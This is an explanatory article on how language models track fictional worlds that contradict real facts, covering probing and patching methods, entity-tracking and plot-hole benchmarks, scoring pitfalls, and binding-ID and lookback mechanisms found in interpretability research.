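# How language models track fictional worlds that contradict reality

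## What it means to keep a story's facts apart from real ones

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, one small unit at a time. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, from which the models learn many facts about the world, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. People also use the models to read, write and discuss fiction, where such facts often don't hold. If a novelist puts the tower in Rome, a model has to use that location when answering questions about the novel, but it should still direct a real tourist to Paris.

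A *story fact* is true in the story, whether or not it is true in reality, and a *real-world fact* is true in reality. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call it a *knowledge conflict* when the text a model is given contradicts its parametric knowledge.

Fiction can reach a model in several ways. Someone may make up a world in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. The model's training data may include an established *fictional universe*, such as that of Harry Potter. Researchers may also train the model on facts they have invented. A world made up in the prompt is the easiest to study because the researcher controls every word of it.

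### How a model reads a story

The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the *residual stream*.

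Two kinds of component do the adding. *Attention heads* carry information between tokens: a head working at one token can read the residual stream there and at every earlier token, but never at a later one. *Feed-forward layers*, also known as MLPs, work on one token at a time. In the notation of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), slightly simplified, with $h_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$, a feed-forward layer does just this:

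$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{MLP}(h_i)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate numbers it computes are its *activations*. They change with each new text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Attention heads only use information from the current token and earlier ones. If a question comes after a story, the activations at the story's tokens therefore cannot depend on the question, but those at the question's tokens can depend on the entire story.

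To find out what activations contain, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from them. In the common version, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) spells out, the probe is a logistic regression:

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(xW)$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $W$ is a list of weights that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. One might train such a probe on thousands of stories, with $y=1$ wherever a certain object ends up in Cairo, and then test it on new stories. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes in live systems, describes the residual stream as the standard place to probe. It also repeats a known warning that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. For example, a probe that had only learned to detect the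 word "Cairo" could score well on those stories, but its score wouldn't show where the model represents the object as being.

A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers usually check this with *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which researchers run the model on one text and save its activations, then run it on an alternative text. They then rerun the alternative text with a single component's activation swapped for the saved one, and compare the results with and without the swap. Suppose an object goes to Cairo in one story and to Lima in another that is otherwise identical. If copying an activation from the Lima run into the Cairo run changes the model's answer to "Lima", then that activation carried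 the destination in a form the model could use.

### One tower, three cities

In a very short story, the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, where visitors climb it to look down on the Colosseum. One night a wizard picks the tower up and sets it down in Cairo.

Cairo is the tower's location in the *current state*, which is what holds in the story after all the changes described so far. Rome is its location in the earlier state. Paris is its real-world location, and the word "Paris" appears nowhere in the story. Because the three cities differ, a model's answer helps show where it came from. When asked where the tower is at the end of the story, a model that answers "Paris" has probably used its parametric knowledge, while one that answers "Rome" picked up the invented fact but missed the move.

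Without the wizard, Rome would be the only location in the story, and a model could answer correctly by repeating it. Because he moves the tower, the model needs *entity tracking*, which means keeping up with where things are and what they are like as the text changes them. It also needs *binding*, which links each entity to its own attributes rather than another entity's. If the wizard later moves the Colosseum to Oslo, for example, the model should still place the tower in Cairo.

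Rome and Cairo are both in the prompt, so the model's attention heads can go back to them at any later token. The model might therefore recover the story's earlier state by rereading, even if it had kept no record of it. It can't recover the real-world fact, Paris, this way because it has only its weights to draw on for that.

### What "written over" can mean

Reading a prompt does not change a model's weights. If a model answered correctly when asked where the Eiffel Tower is before reading a story that moves it, the model will still answer correctly in a new conversation without the story, however strongly the story affected its answers in the earlier one. Anyone who suspects that a story has overwritten a fact therefore has to specify where in the model's processing the fact was lost.

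While the story is in the prompt, the real-world fact may be missing from the model's answers, so that it says "Cairo" when a user asks where the tower stands in reality. The fact may also be missing from the activations, so that no probe finds Paris in them and no patch shows the model using it. It can be missing from the answers but present in the activations, as when a model misreads the question as one about the story and answers "Cairo" while a probe can still read Paris from its residual stream. *Overwriting in activations* is the stronger claim that, while the story is in the prompt, neither the activations nor the answers will yield the real-world fact. This is hard to establish, since a probe may fail only because it was applied to the wrong layer or token.

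*Overwriting in weights* would mean that the model no longer has the real fact, even when the story is absent from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, sort the ways of giving a model a false belief into prompting, directly editing the place in the weights that stores a fact, and fine-tuning, which is further training on new text. Only editing and fine-tuning change the weights, and experiments are needed to determine whether training on invented facts erases the true ones or only suppresses them.

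### Three hypotheses about the tower

Under the *separate storage* hypothesis, the model can use the story's fact to answer questions about the story and can still recover and use the real-world fact. It only needs to be able to retrieve Paris from its weights when someone asks about the real Eiffel Tower, without interference from the story. It does not have to keep Paris in its activations at every word of the story.

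Overwriting in activations would look more like a single slot for the tower's location. The story would fill the slot with Rome and then with Cairo, and the model could not retrieve Paris while the story was in the prompt. It already looks doubtful that plain fiction overwrites facts wholesale. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model's internal marking of what is factual changed very little after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, but much more after conversations that had the model play a role.

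The third, more modest hypothesis is that the model has no standing representation of the story world. On this view, its activations contain something like notes on the text (a tower, Rome, a wizard, Cairo), but nothing in them represents "the tower is now in Cairo" until a question arrives. Attention heads then retrieve information from these notes, and the model constructs an answer. Some experiments suggest that models do at least part of this work only when asked.

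Applied to the tower, the hypotheses lead to these expectations:

| Test | Separate storage | Overwriting in activations | No standing story world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask where the tower is at the end of the story | Cairo | Cairo | Cairo |
| Ask where the tower is in reality, with the story in the prompt | Paris | Cairo, or perhaps Rome | Paris |
| Look for Paris in the activations while the model answers the reality question | Present and usable | Absent | Present and usable |
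| Look for the tower's current location in the activations before any question | Cairo, linked to the tower | Cairo, linked to the tower | The pieces of the story, with no up-to-date location |
| Ask where the tower is in a new conversation, without the story | Paris | Paris | Paris |

The correct answer, "Cairo", barely helps to choose between the hypotheses, because they all predict it. A model could also produce it by naming the last city in the text, without representing a story world at all. The reality question is more informative, since the answer "Paris" is evidence against overwriting. But a model that ignored the story would also answer "Paris", so the investigator has to ask the same model both questions about the same story and consider the answers together.

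Even a perfect pair of answers can't show whether the model stores the story's facts separately or works out the answer when asked. Both possibilities produce the same replies in the table and differ only in what the activations contain before the question. Telling them apart requires examining the activations at the story's own tokens. A trace of "Cairo" there isn't enough, because the word is in the text and will leave some trace whatever the model has understood. A fair comparison would use two longer stories. In one, the wizard carries the tower to Cairo and the Colosseum to Oslo; in the other, he carries the tower to Oslo and the Colosseum to Cairo. A probe for the tower's location should then separate the stories even though both mention both cities, and patching should show that the model's answer depends on what the probe found.

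Real models may well fall between these hypotheses. A model could keep track of where the story's main object is but work out the locations of minor objects only when asked. It could still be able to retrieve Paris during a three-sentence story but lose it partway through a long one. The hypotheses are most useful for describing how a model handles a single fact at a given point in a given story.

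### What happens in human readers

Psychologists asked much the same question about people well before language models could be tested. In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice (1991) used short stories to introduce fictional facts, then examined how far readers had absorbed those facts into their knowledge of the real world. The characters discuss various real topics and treat some plainly false statements as true, such as the claim that most forms of mental illness are contagious. When readers later judged whether various statements were true, they took longer than expected to reject the false ones that the characters had accepted.

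Readers who rejected the falsehood clearly still held the true belief, but the story affected how long they took to respond. Counting right and wrong verdicts would not have revealed this effect, much as checking only whether a model's answers are correct can miss what happens in its activations.

Gerrig and Prentice ran two experiments on how readers represent fictional information. In the first, fictional information entered readers' judgments about beliefs, which suggests that they had incorporated it into what they knew. In the second, the same kind of information remained partly compartmentalised from real-world knowledge. They concluded that readers form "hybrid representations" of fictional information. Readers therefore neither keep fiction entirely separate nor let it completely overwrite what they know, and there is no obvious reason to expect a language model to separate the two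 more cleanly.

How much fiction changes readers' beliefs about the real world, and when, is less settled. In a later experiment by Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis, students read stories set either at their own school or at another one. They came to accept even blatantly false assertions, but only from the stories set elsewhere. In *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) ran three exact replications, which only partly confirmed the results.

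Early researchers, including Gerrig and Prentice, thought people keep fictional facts apart from real ones by linking each remembered fact to the story it came from. In *Memory of Fictional Information*, Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) argue that this link cannot be enough. A children's book may teach real facts and contain talking animals, so knowing that something came from the book does not settle whether it is true. People also know that unicorns are fictional without remembering where they learned it. Gander and colleagues keep memory for the source as one mechanism and add two others, a direct association between the memory and the concept of fiction, and reasoning from the content. A reader could recognize the tower's flight to Cairo as fictional by remembering the story it came from, by associating the memory directly with fiction, or by reasoning that wizards do not move buildings.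 A model could in principle use counterparts of all three, so an investigator could look for these as well as for the two locations.

The comparison is limited because the readers in these experiments judged the story from memory after finishing it, while a model with the tower story in its prompt still has every word available. Reading also changes a person's memory, but a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. A model trained on the story and then questioned without it is a closer match to a human reader.

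## Writing test stories and scoring whether a model follows them

Investigators can't learn much about how a model separates a story from reality unless the model can follow the story. If a story moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and then to Cairo, and the model loses track of where it is, the model's answer about the real tower is hard to interpret. Investigators therefore start by asking plain questions about the story and scoring the answers, without looking at activations. The meaning of a good score depends on what the stories are about.

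| Material | Example | What correct answers suggest | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box puzzle | A watch goes into Box 1 and a jar comes out of Box 2 | The model can combine a starting state with later changes | Whether it does so in ordinary prose |
| Everyday story | Mia moves a coin from a drawer to a basket | It can follow changes in ordinary prose | Whether it guessed from where such things usually go |
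| Invented names | Mia moves a "kel" from a drawer to a basket | It relied on the text, since it knows nothing about kels | What it does when it knows a different answer |
| Altered fact | A wizard moves the Eiffel Tower from Rome to Cairo | It used the story in spite of what it had learned | Whether it can still recover the real-world fact |

Only the altered fact conflicts with something the model learned in training, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Training hasn't taught it where Mia keeps her coin. The other materials are worth trying first because they show whether the model can follow a plot at all. A sensible design is to keep the plot fixed and change only the object, so that the wizard carries a kel from Rome to Cairo in one version and the tower in the other. If the model gets the kel right and the tower wrong, the likely cause is its knowledge of where the tower really is. Some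 benchmarks change many connected facts at once to make a parallel world.

### Box puzzles

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a box puzzle that later researchers have often reused. The text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes a series of operations that put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Box 1 starts with a peach and Box 0 with an apple. A watch then goes into Box 1, a jar comes out of Box 2, and the apple moves to Box 1. The right completion names the peach, the watch and the apple.

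Kim and Schuster define a world as $W=(O,n,m,e)$, where $O$ is the set of objects, $n$ the number of boxes, $m$ the most objects a box can hold and $e$ the expected number in each box at the start. They used 100 nouns for things that fit in a box, with $n=7$, $m=3$ and $e=2$, and generated 2,200 scenarios of 12 operations each. Asking about every box at the start and again after each operation gives

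$$7\times(12+1)=91$$

questions per scenario. An answer counts as correct only if it names everything in the box and nothing else, in any order.

The test design has to block several shortcuts. Objects should not be paired with containers they often appear in in the training data, such as eggs in a bowl. No single phrase should give away the answer, so Kim and Schuster left out any operation that empties a box, because a model could then ignore everything that had happened to that box earlier. Any worked examples should share few words with the test items, and a model should not be able to succeed by filling slots in a fixed template. Kim and Schuster took these precautions because they had reanalysed an earlier probing study and found that most of its success came from trivial cases.

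They also compared the models with a fairly strong random baseline, which picks up to three objects from the clauses that mention the box. On boxes whose contents had changed, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 consistently beat this baseline in their main comparison. After seven operations on a box, GPT-3.5 still gave the complete contents in more than a quarter of cases. Google's Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the starting contents, so they scored very well on boxes whose contents ended as they began and very badly on the rest, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

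These results are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, they suggested that models needed to be trained on large amounts of computer code to track entities, because GPT-3.5 had been and the models that failed had not. Kim and Schuster also showed that a smaller model trained mainly on text could learn the task with further training. More recently, Tang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, performs well on puzzles with several operations even without worked examples.

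### Everyday stories

Few people could follow twelve operations on seven boxes without a pen, so a model that fails may have trouble with the puzzle rather than with reading. To get closer to ordinary reading, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories about someone tidying a room and gave them to people and models. In one, Mia puts a pen in a box and notices a coin in a drawer. She moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The question is where the coin is.

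The stories come in five levels of complexity. At level one, an object goes into a container and stays there, and at level two it moves once. Level three has two objects and three containers. Level four has three objects whose movements interleave, and level five has four objects and four containers. A program filled templates with names, objects and containers, so the exact stories could not have been in any model's training data.

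Drożdż and Heilbron asked about each object's final location in two ways. The explicit question ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The coin is in the", and the model has to write the missing word. For the implicit question, they compared two ways of continuing the story. In the right one, Mia later picks up the coin from the basket, and in the wrong one she picks it up from somewhere else. They added up the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of each continuation,

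$$\sum_j \log P(c_j \mid \text{story}, c_1,\dots,c_{j-1}),$$

and counted the model as correct if the right continuation scored higher. Here $c_j$ is the continuation's $j$th token. People simply chose between two options.

The human sample was 48 native English speakers, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task from that task's analysis. This left 41 people for the explicit questions, who averaged 75.3%, and 43 for the implicit ones, who averaged 79.3%. Accuracy fell from 87.2% at level one to 65.0% at level four on explicit questions, and from 89.0% to 76.0% on implicit ones. Each additional level cut the odds of a correct answer by about a third. Participants did not attempt level five because people in a pilot had already found level four demanding.

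Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open models with about 70 billion parameters, were close to perfect at every level. To find the smallest model that could follow the stories, Drożdż and Heilbron tested Pythia, a family of open models in a range of sizes. Pythia's accuracy on the implicit questions rose with every increase in size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Earlier work with the boxes had put the minimum at billions of parameters plus extra training on code. The new result does not settle whether training on code matters, because Pythia's training data included some.

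The form of the question made a large difference. OLMo 2, another open model family, includes base versions trained only to continue text and versions trained further to follow instructions. The base model with 1 billion parameters scored 88.5% on the implicit questions. After instruction training, it scored 78.0% on the implicit questions and only 55.3% on the explicit ones. A researcher who used only explicit questions might have concluded that a model of this size could barely follow a story. At 32 billion parameters, the instruction-trained version answered 93.5% of the explicit questions correctly.

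A model could also do well by guessing that a key belongs in a box. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore reran the stories with pronounceable non-words, such as "kel" and "pothlard", and with improbable objects, such as a kidney, a volcano and justice. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its level on the ordinary stories for every family of models and both kinds of question. Yet the models assigned the stories with improbable objects probabilities at least $10^8$ times lower than the ordinary ones, so they were sensitive to the change. This is good evidence that they were following the plot and not relying on familiar pairings.

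Experiments that place unlikely objects in a drawer test whether models can track a story, but they do not show that models can keep fiction apart from fact. A kidney in a drawer is improbable, but it contradicts no fact that a model has learned. A volcano in a drawer is physically impossible, but a model has no stored answer for where that volcano is. It does have one for the Eiffel Tower, so a model could pass all these experiments and still say "Paris" when asked where the tower stands in a story that moves it elsewhere.

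### Plot holes

Knowing where a coin is requires much less than noticing that a story has contradicted itself. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a benchmark called FlawedFictions around this harder task. They treat a plot hole as a statement that the rest of the story shows to be false. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of statements that hold in a story $f$, then $\phi_e$ is an error when

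$$\text{isTrue}(f,\mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi_e\})\implies\text{isTrue}(f,\neg\phi_e).$$

If a story says that a miller is blind, for example, a later line in which he reads a letter would contradict it. To notice the contradiction, readers also need to know something from outside the text, such as that reading a letter takes sight.

To make the flawed stories, Ahuja and colleagues had a language model divide an old tale into three acts and pick out a fact from the first. A model then rewrote the tale as if that fact were false. They joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts to make a story that should contradict itself. At least three people checked each candidate that survived an automatic filter, and about 70% passed. The benchmark contains 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, with an average length of 731 words. The model being tested must say whether a story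 contains an error, and in a stricter version it must also point to a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. A second set has 200 stories that average about 2,700 words.

| | Short: is there an error? | Short: where is it? | Long: is there an error? | Long: where is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
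| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |

Llama 3.3, which was almost perfect on the tidying stories, did little better than chance here. On the long stories, even o1, the best of the models, barely beat always answering "no error". Giving o1 more room to reason did not help. The human figures come from nine undergraduates studying English, who read 50 of the short stories.

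Some of the models' mistakes were in tracking the story, such as miscounting the characters still alive. Models also sometimes treated the magic in a fairy tale as a logical error, as if the tale had to obey real-world rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected when a character who had vowed never to try the same suit twice tried on several different suits. People rarely made such errors and mostly overlooked details.

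Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, later got a much higher score from a much smaller model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on part of the benchmark by rewarding it for correct answers, and its accuracy on the short stories rose from 57% to 89%. With a method for shortening its reasoning and a penalty for long answers, it reached 94% while writing only about six tokens per story. The model may have learned to spot contradictions quickly, but a simpler explanation is that it learned to recognise passages rewritten by GPT-4-turbo, which appear in the flawed stories and not in the sound ones. The test set was also small, at about 62 stories, so the gap between 89% and 94% is only three stories.

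### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of stories, most of them adapted from a psychology experiment on reading. The two stories in a pair contain the same target sentence and differ only in an earlier passage, so the target contradicts one story and fits the other. For example, a target sentence in which Mary orders a cheeseburger contradicts an earlier passage that describes her as a vegetarian.

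One internal measure was perplexity, which is high when a model finds a piece of text hard to predict. For a target sentence of $n$ tokens following a story $s$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(t\mid s)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(t_j\mid s,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\right).$$

All six models that de Langis and colleagues tested had higher average perplexity on the target when it contradicted the story. The researchers also trained probes on the activations at the target's last token. In the first version of the study, which used 25 pairs, the probes distinguished incoherent stories from coherent ones with 80% to 96% accuracy.

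The models' own judgements were much less reliable. Asked to rate coherence from 1 to 7, Llama-3.1-8B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.26 and the incoherent ones 6.03. Llama-3.1-70B separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. De Langis and colleagues converted the models' coherence judgements into accuracies, which ranged from 52% to 77%. The probe at the target was more accurate in every model. Two of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but this did not make them as accurate as the probe, and it sometimes led them to object to harmless details.

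This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples and researchers had already chosen where to apply them, while the models had to find the problem unaided. The probes may also have detected surprise rather than contradiction, as de Langis and colleagues acknowledge. A cheeseburger is an unexpected order for a vegetarian, but good stories contain many unexpected events that contradict nothing. A fairer test would add a third version in which the target is surprising but possible, perhaps because Mary is buying dinner for her brother.

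Part of the gap may come from where the model represents the information. Probes at the last token of the story scored about 82% for the two largest models and between 60% and 68% for the others, lower than probes at the target. The information may have faded by the end of the story, or it may have stayed at the target, where attention heads could still have retrieved it if the question had caused them to attend there.

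De Langis and colleagues also suggest that models are better at detecting events that contradict a setting, such as jeans in a formal restaurant, than events that contradict a character's traits. That would matter for fiction because general knowledge covers dress codes, but only the story establishes that Mary is a vegetarian. The perplexity figures give this limited support. On the 18 original pairs, Llama-3.1-70B's perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits and from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings. The increase for settings is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity nearly doubled in both cases. The probes did do better on settings, though there were only 10 pairs of that kind.

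The models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. More recent tests involve writing stories. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), models had to keep to established facts and required plot points while another party tried to push the story off course. Only 42% of runs with GPT-5.2, the best model tested, lasted 20 turns. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that models still make systematic errors when writing long stories, especially about facts and time. These results do not show that newer models misread the stories they are given, because a model can contradict a fact in its writing that it would have recalled if asked.

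### Scoring the answers

For a story that alters a fact, a wrong answer can be as informative as a right one. Suppose an investigator writes 100 stories on the pattern of the Eiffel Tower. Each story puts a famous object in a new place and then moves it. Two models then answer the question of where the object is at the end. These counts are invented:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Current state (Cairo) | 70 | 70 |
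| Earlier state (Rome) | 24 | 3 |
| Real-world fact (Paris) | 2 | 23 |
| Anything else | 4 | 4 |

Both models are 70% accurate, but they have different problems. Model A uses the invented facts but often misses the move. Model B rarely does, but in almost a quarter of the stories it gives the location it learned in training. Better tracking would help Model A but do little for Model B. If the investigator reported only accuracy, readers couldn't tell the two models apart and might mistake Model A's errors for a failure to separate fiction from fact.

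Earlier states have their own row because models do give them as answers. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models long lists in which the values of 46 items changed up to 400 times each, and asked for the latest value of each item. Accuracy fell steadily as changes accumulated, and most errors were values the item had held earlier. Telling the models to ignore outdated values hardly helped. Across the 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), old values interfered with recall of new ones more than new values interfered with recall of old ones, and invented answers stayed below 1%. These lists are much more repetitive than stories, but a story in which the tower moves a dozen times might cause similar errors.

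An investigator should also set the rules for sorting answers before seeing any of them. A program that looks for the word "Rome" will wrongly count "It has left Rome and is now in Cairo" as an answer of Rome. Drożdż and Heilbron accepted any response that included the name of the right container, but they had told the models to answer with a single word. Longer answers may need a human reader, especially if they give both the real and the fictional location.

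The size of a test limits how precisely it can compare models. With 70 correct answers out of 100, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way. Each story question also needs to be scored together with the matching question about reality, because separate totals don't show how often a model got both right. If a model gets 70 out of 100 right on each set, it may have got both right for as few as 40 objects or as many as 70.

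### Recency, guessing and memorised text

A model may name the right place only because the text mentioned it last. Drożdż and Heilbron controlled for this by asking about different objects in the same story. Once they allowed for complexity, an object's position in the story had no significant effect among people. But always naming the last container gives the right answer in six of the eleven sample stories they print for the explicit question. If all the stories follow these patterns, this rule would be right for about 78% of the mix that people saw, slightly above the human average on explicit questions. It fails in three of the four samples at level five, so the hardest stories are the most useful for detecting the shortcut. In the tower story, the wizard could finish by moving the Colosseum to Oslo, which would make the last city mentioned the wrong answer.

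Guessing inflates scores when there are few options. If a model knows the answer to a share $p$ of two-way questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy $a$ is

$$a=p+\frac{1-p}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=2a-1.$$

By this calculation, the smallest Pythia model, which scored 53.5%, answered only 7% of the questions without guessing, and the largest answered 79%. However, models seldom guess at random. In the sample implicit question at level one, the wrong continuation takes a photo from a drawer the story never mentioned, so a model could pass by favouring containers that have already appeared. Level two is a much better test because the wrong continuation uses the container the object has just left. A model may also favour some answers over others. Writing each story twice with the destinations swapped reveals this, since a model that favours Cairo will do well on one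 version and badly on the other.

Freshly generated stories mostly avoid the problem of memorised text, but FlawedFictions starts from published tales, many of which models have probably read. A model that remembers the original might notice that the ending has changed without seeing what the new ending contradicts. The stricter version of the task partly guards against this by requiring the model to point to the sentences that contradict each other.

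Altered facts need the opposite check, because the model must already know the real answer. The investigator first asks each question without a story and drops the objects the model gets wrong. If a model doesn't know where the Colosseum is, a story that moves it doesn't contradict anything the model knows. Models know different things, so each ends up with a slightly different test, and a fair comparison between them uses only the objects they all know.

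## Finding how a model links characters to their attributes

A model that correctly answers questions about a story has tracked which attributes belong to which character, but its answers don't show how. For example, a story set in an invented land called Vell might say that Orla is a baker and Finn is a thief. The story would contain the same words if their jobs were swapped, so the model has to represent which name goes with which job. Researchers call this the *binding problem*. The model couldn't have learned the jobs of invented characters in training, so the link has to be somewhere in its activations.

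### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve the problem with abstract labels, which they call *binding IDs*. The model gives a name and its attribute the same ID and gives the next pair a different one. The ID is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word itself:

$$\begin{aligned}
Z_{\text{Orla}}&=f(\text{Orla})+b^E_0 & Z_{\text{baker}}&=f(\text{baker})+b^A_0\\
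Z_{\text{Finn}}&=f(\text{Finn})+b^E_1 & Z_{\text{thief}}&=f(\text{thief})+b^A_1
\end{aligned}$$

Here $Z$ is the activation at a word, $f$ is the content vector, which represents the word, and $b$ is the binding vector. The superscripts distinguish entities ($E$) from attributes ($A$), and the subscripts number the pairs. Later layers can detect that $b^E_0$ and $b^A_0$ match, although the two vectors are not identical. To output what Orla does, the model finds the attribute whose binding vector matches hers.

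If this account is right, swapping the binding vectors should swap the jobs. An investigator can't read those vectors off directly, since each activation is a sum, but can estimate the difference between two of them. The method is to subtract the activation at the first attribute from the activation at the second and average the result over many texts with different names and attributes. The content averages out, which leaves

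$$\Delta_A=b^A_1-b^A_0.$$

The investigator then adds $\Delta_A$ to the activation at "baker" and subtracts it from the one at "thief":

$$\begin{aligned}
Z_{\text{baker}}+\Delta_A&=f(\text{baker})+b^A_1\\
Z_{\text{thief}}-\Delta_A&=f(\text{thief})+b^A_0
\end{aligned}$$

The word "thief" now has the binding vector that matches Orla's. When asked about her job, the model should output "thief", even though she is still a baker in the text.

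Feng and Steinhardt ran this test on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. They gave the model texts in which, for example, one person lived in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each lived in. They estimated the differences from 500 samples and scored the answers against the original text.

| Binding vectors swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
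|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The attributes' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The score compares only the answers that fit the places in the text, so a result near zero means that the model almost always gave the other person's city. The last row is the most persuasive. Making both swaps brought back the original answers, whereas if each had merely damaged the activations, the two together should have done more damage. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so a disturbance of this size is not enough by itself to change the answers.

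The IDs also seem to be fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt erased the binding information from texts with three people and replaced it with vectors taken from other tasks. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors and 33% for guessing. Vectors from short biographies, whose attributes were several words long, restored it to only 47%. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. On at least one task, which involved question answering, the model bound entities to attributes differently.

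Characters in a novel usually have more than one attribute. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studied texts with several kinds of relation and found something like a grid in the activations, with one index for the entity and another for the relation. The model would then use different cells to answer where Orla lives and what her job is.

### Why models develop binding IDs

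The same kind of swap can help explain where binding IDs come from. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in fresh pairings, so a model could not succeed by memorising who was tall. Li and Webb then swapped the binding vectors and counted how often the model's answer changed to the other attribute.

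The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. It was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, but at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary tested. It fell to 44% when each token had appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute in training. The design of the network mattered much less. A network made only of feed-forward layers, with no attention, also reached 100%.

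This fits the earlier finding that models follow stories about a "kel" as well as stories about a coin. If varied data leads a model to use labels that don't depend on particular words, those labels should work for names that weren't in its training data. But these were small networks trained on five-token puzzles, and Li and Webb caution that it is unclear how such learning happens in large models trained on mixed text.

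### Lookbacks

A binding ID shows that two words belong together, but the model still has to find the right word to answer a question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. The stories used involve two characters and two opaque containers. In a typical one, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds.

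An attention head computes a *query* at the current token, compares it with a *key* from each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys match best. In what Prakash and colleagues call a *lookback*, the model has placed copies of the same information at two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the *address*, and it is stored alongside a *payload*, the information the model may need later. The copy at the later token is the *pointer*. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and copies the payload to the later token.

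For the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B goes through these steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which records whether it came first or second among its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup the second container and coffee the second drink.
2. It copies Carla's and the cup's IDs to the token "coffee", where they serve as an address. The payload beside them is the ID for "second drink".
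3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs reach the last token of the prompt. An attention head matches them with the address and retrieves "second drink".
4. "Second drink" then serves as a pointer itself. Another lookback follows it to the token "coffee" and fetches the word.

The best evidence for these steps comes from a patch that makes the model give an answer it gives for neither story on its own. In the original story the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other story Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as it would if they had copied the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the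 original story. The patch had evidently carried over "first drink" rather than a word, and the model then looked up that drink in the original story.

Characters may also learn things by watching each other. If Carla can't see what Bob is doing, the correct answer to what she thinks is in the jar is "unknown". When a sentence states that she can observe him, the model creates a *visibility ID* at that sentence and uses another lookback to add Bob's knowledge to Carla's. Prakash and colleagues are less sure about this part. The payload appears to be the observed character's ordering ID, but they could not confirm this using stories with only two characters.

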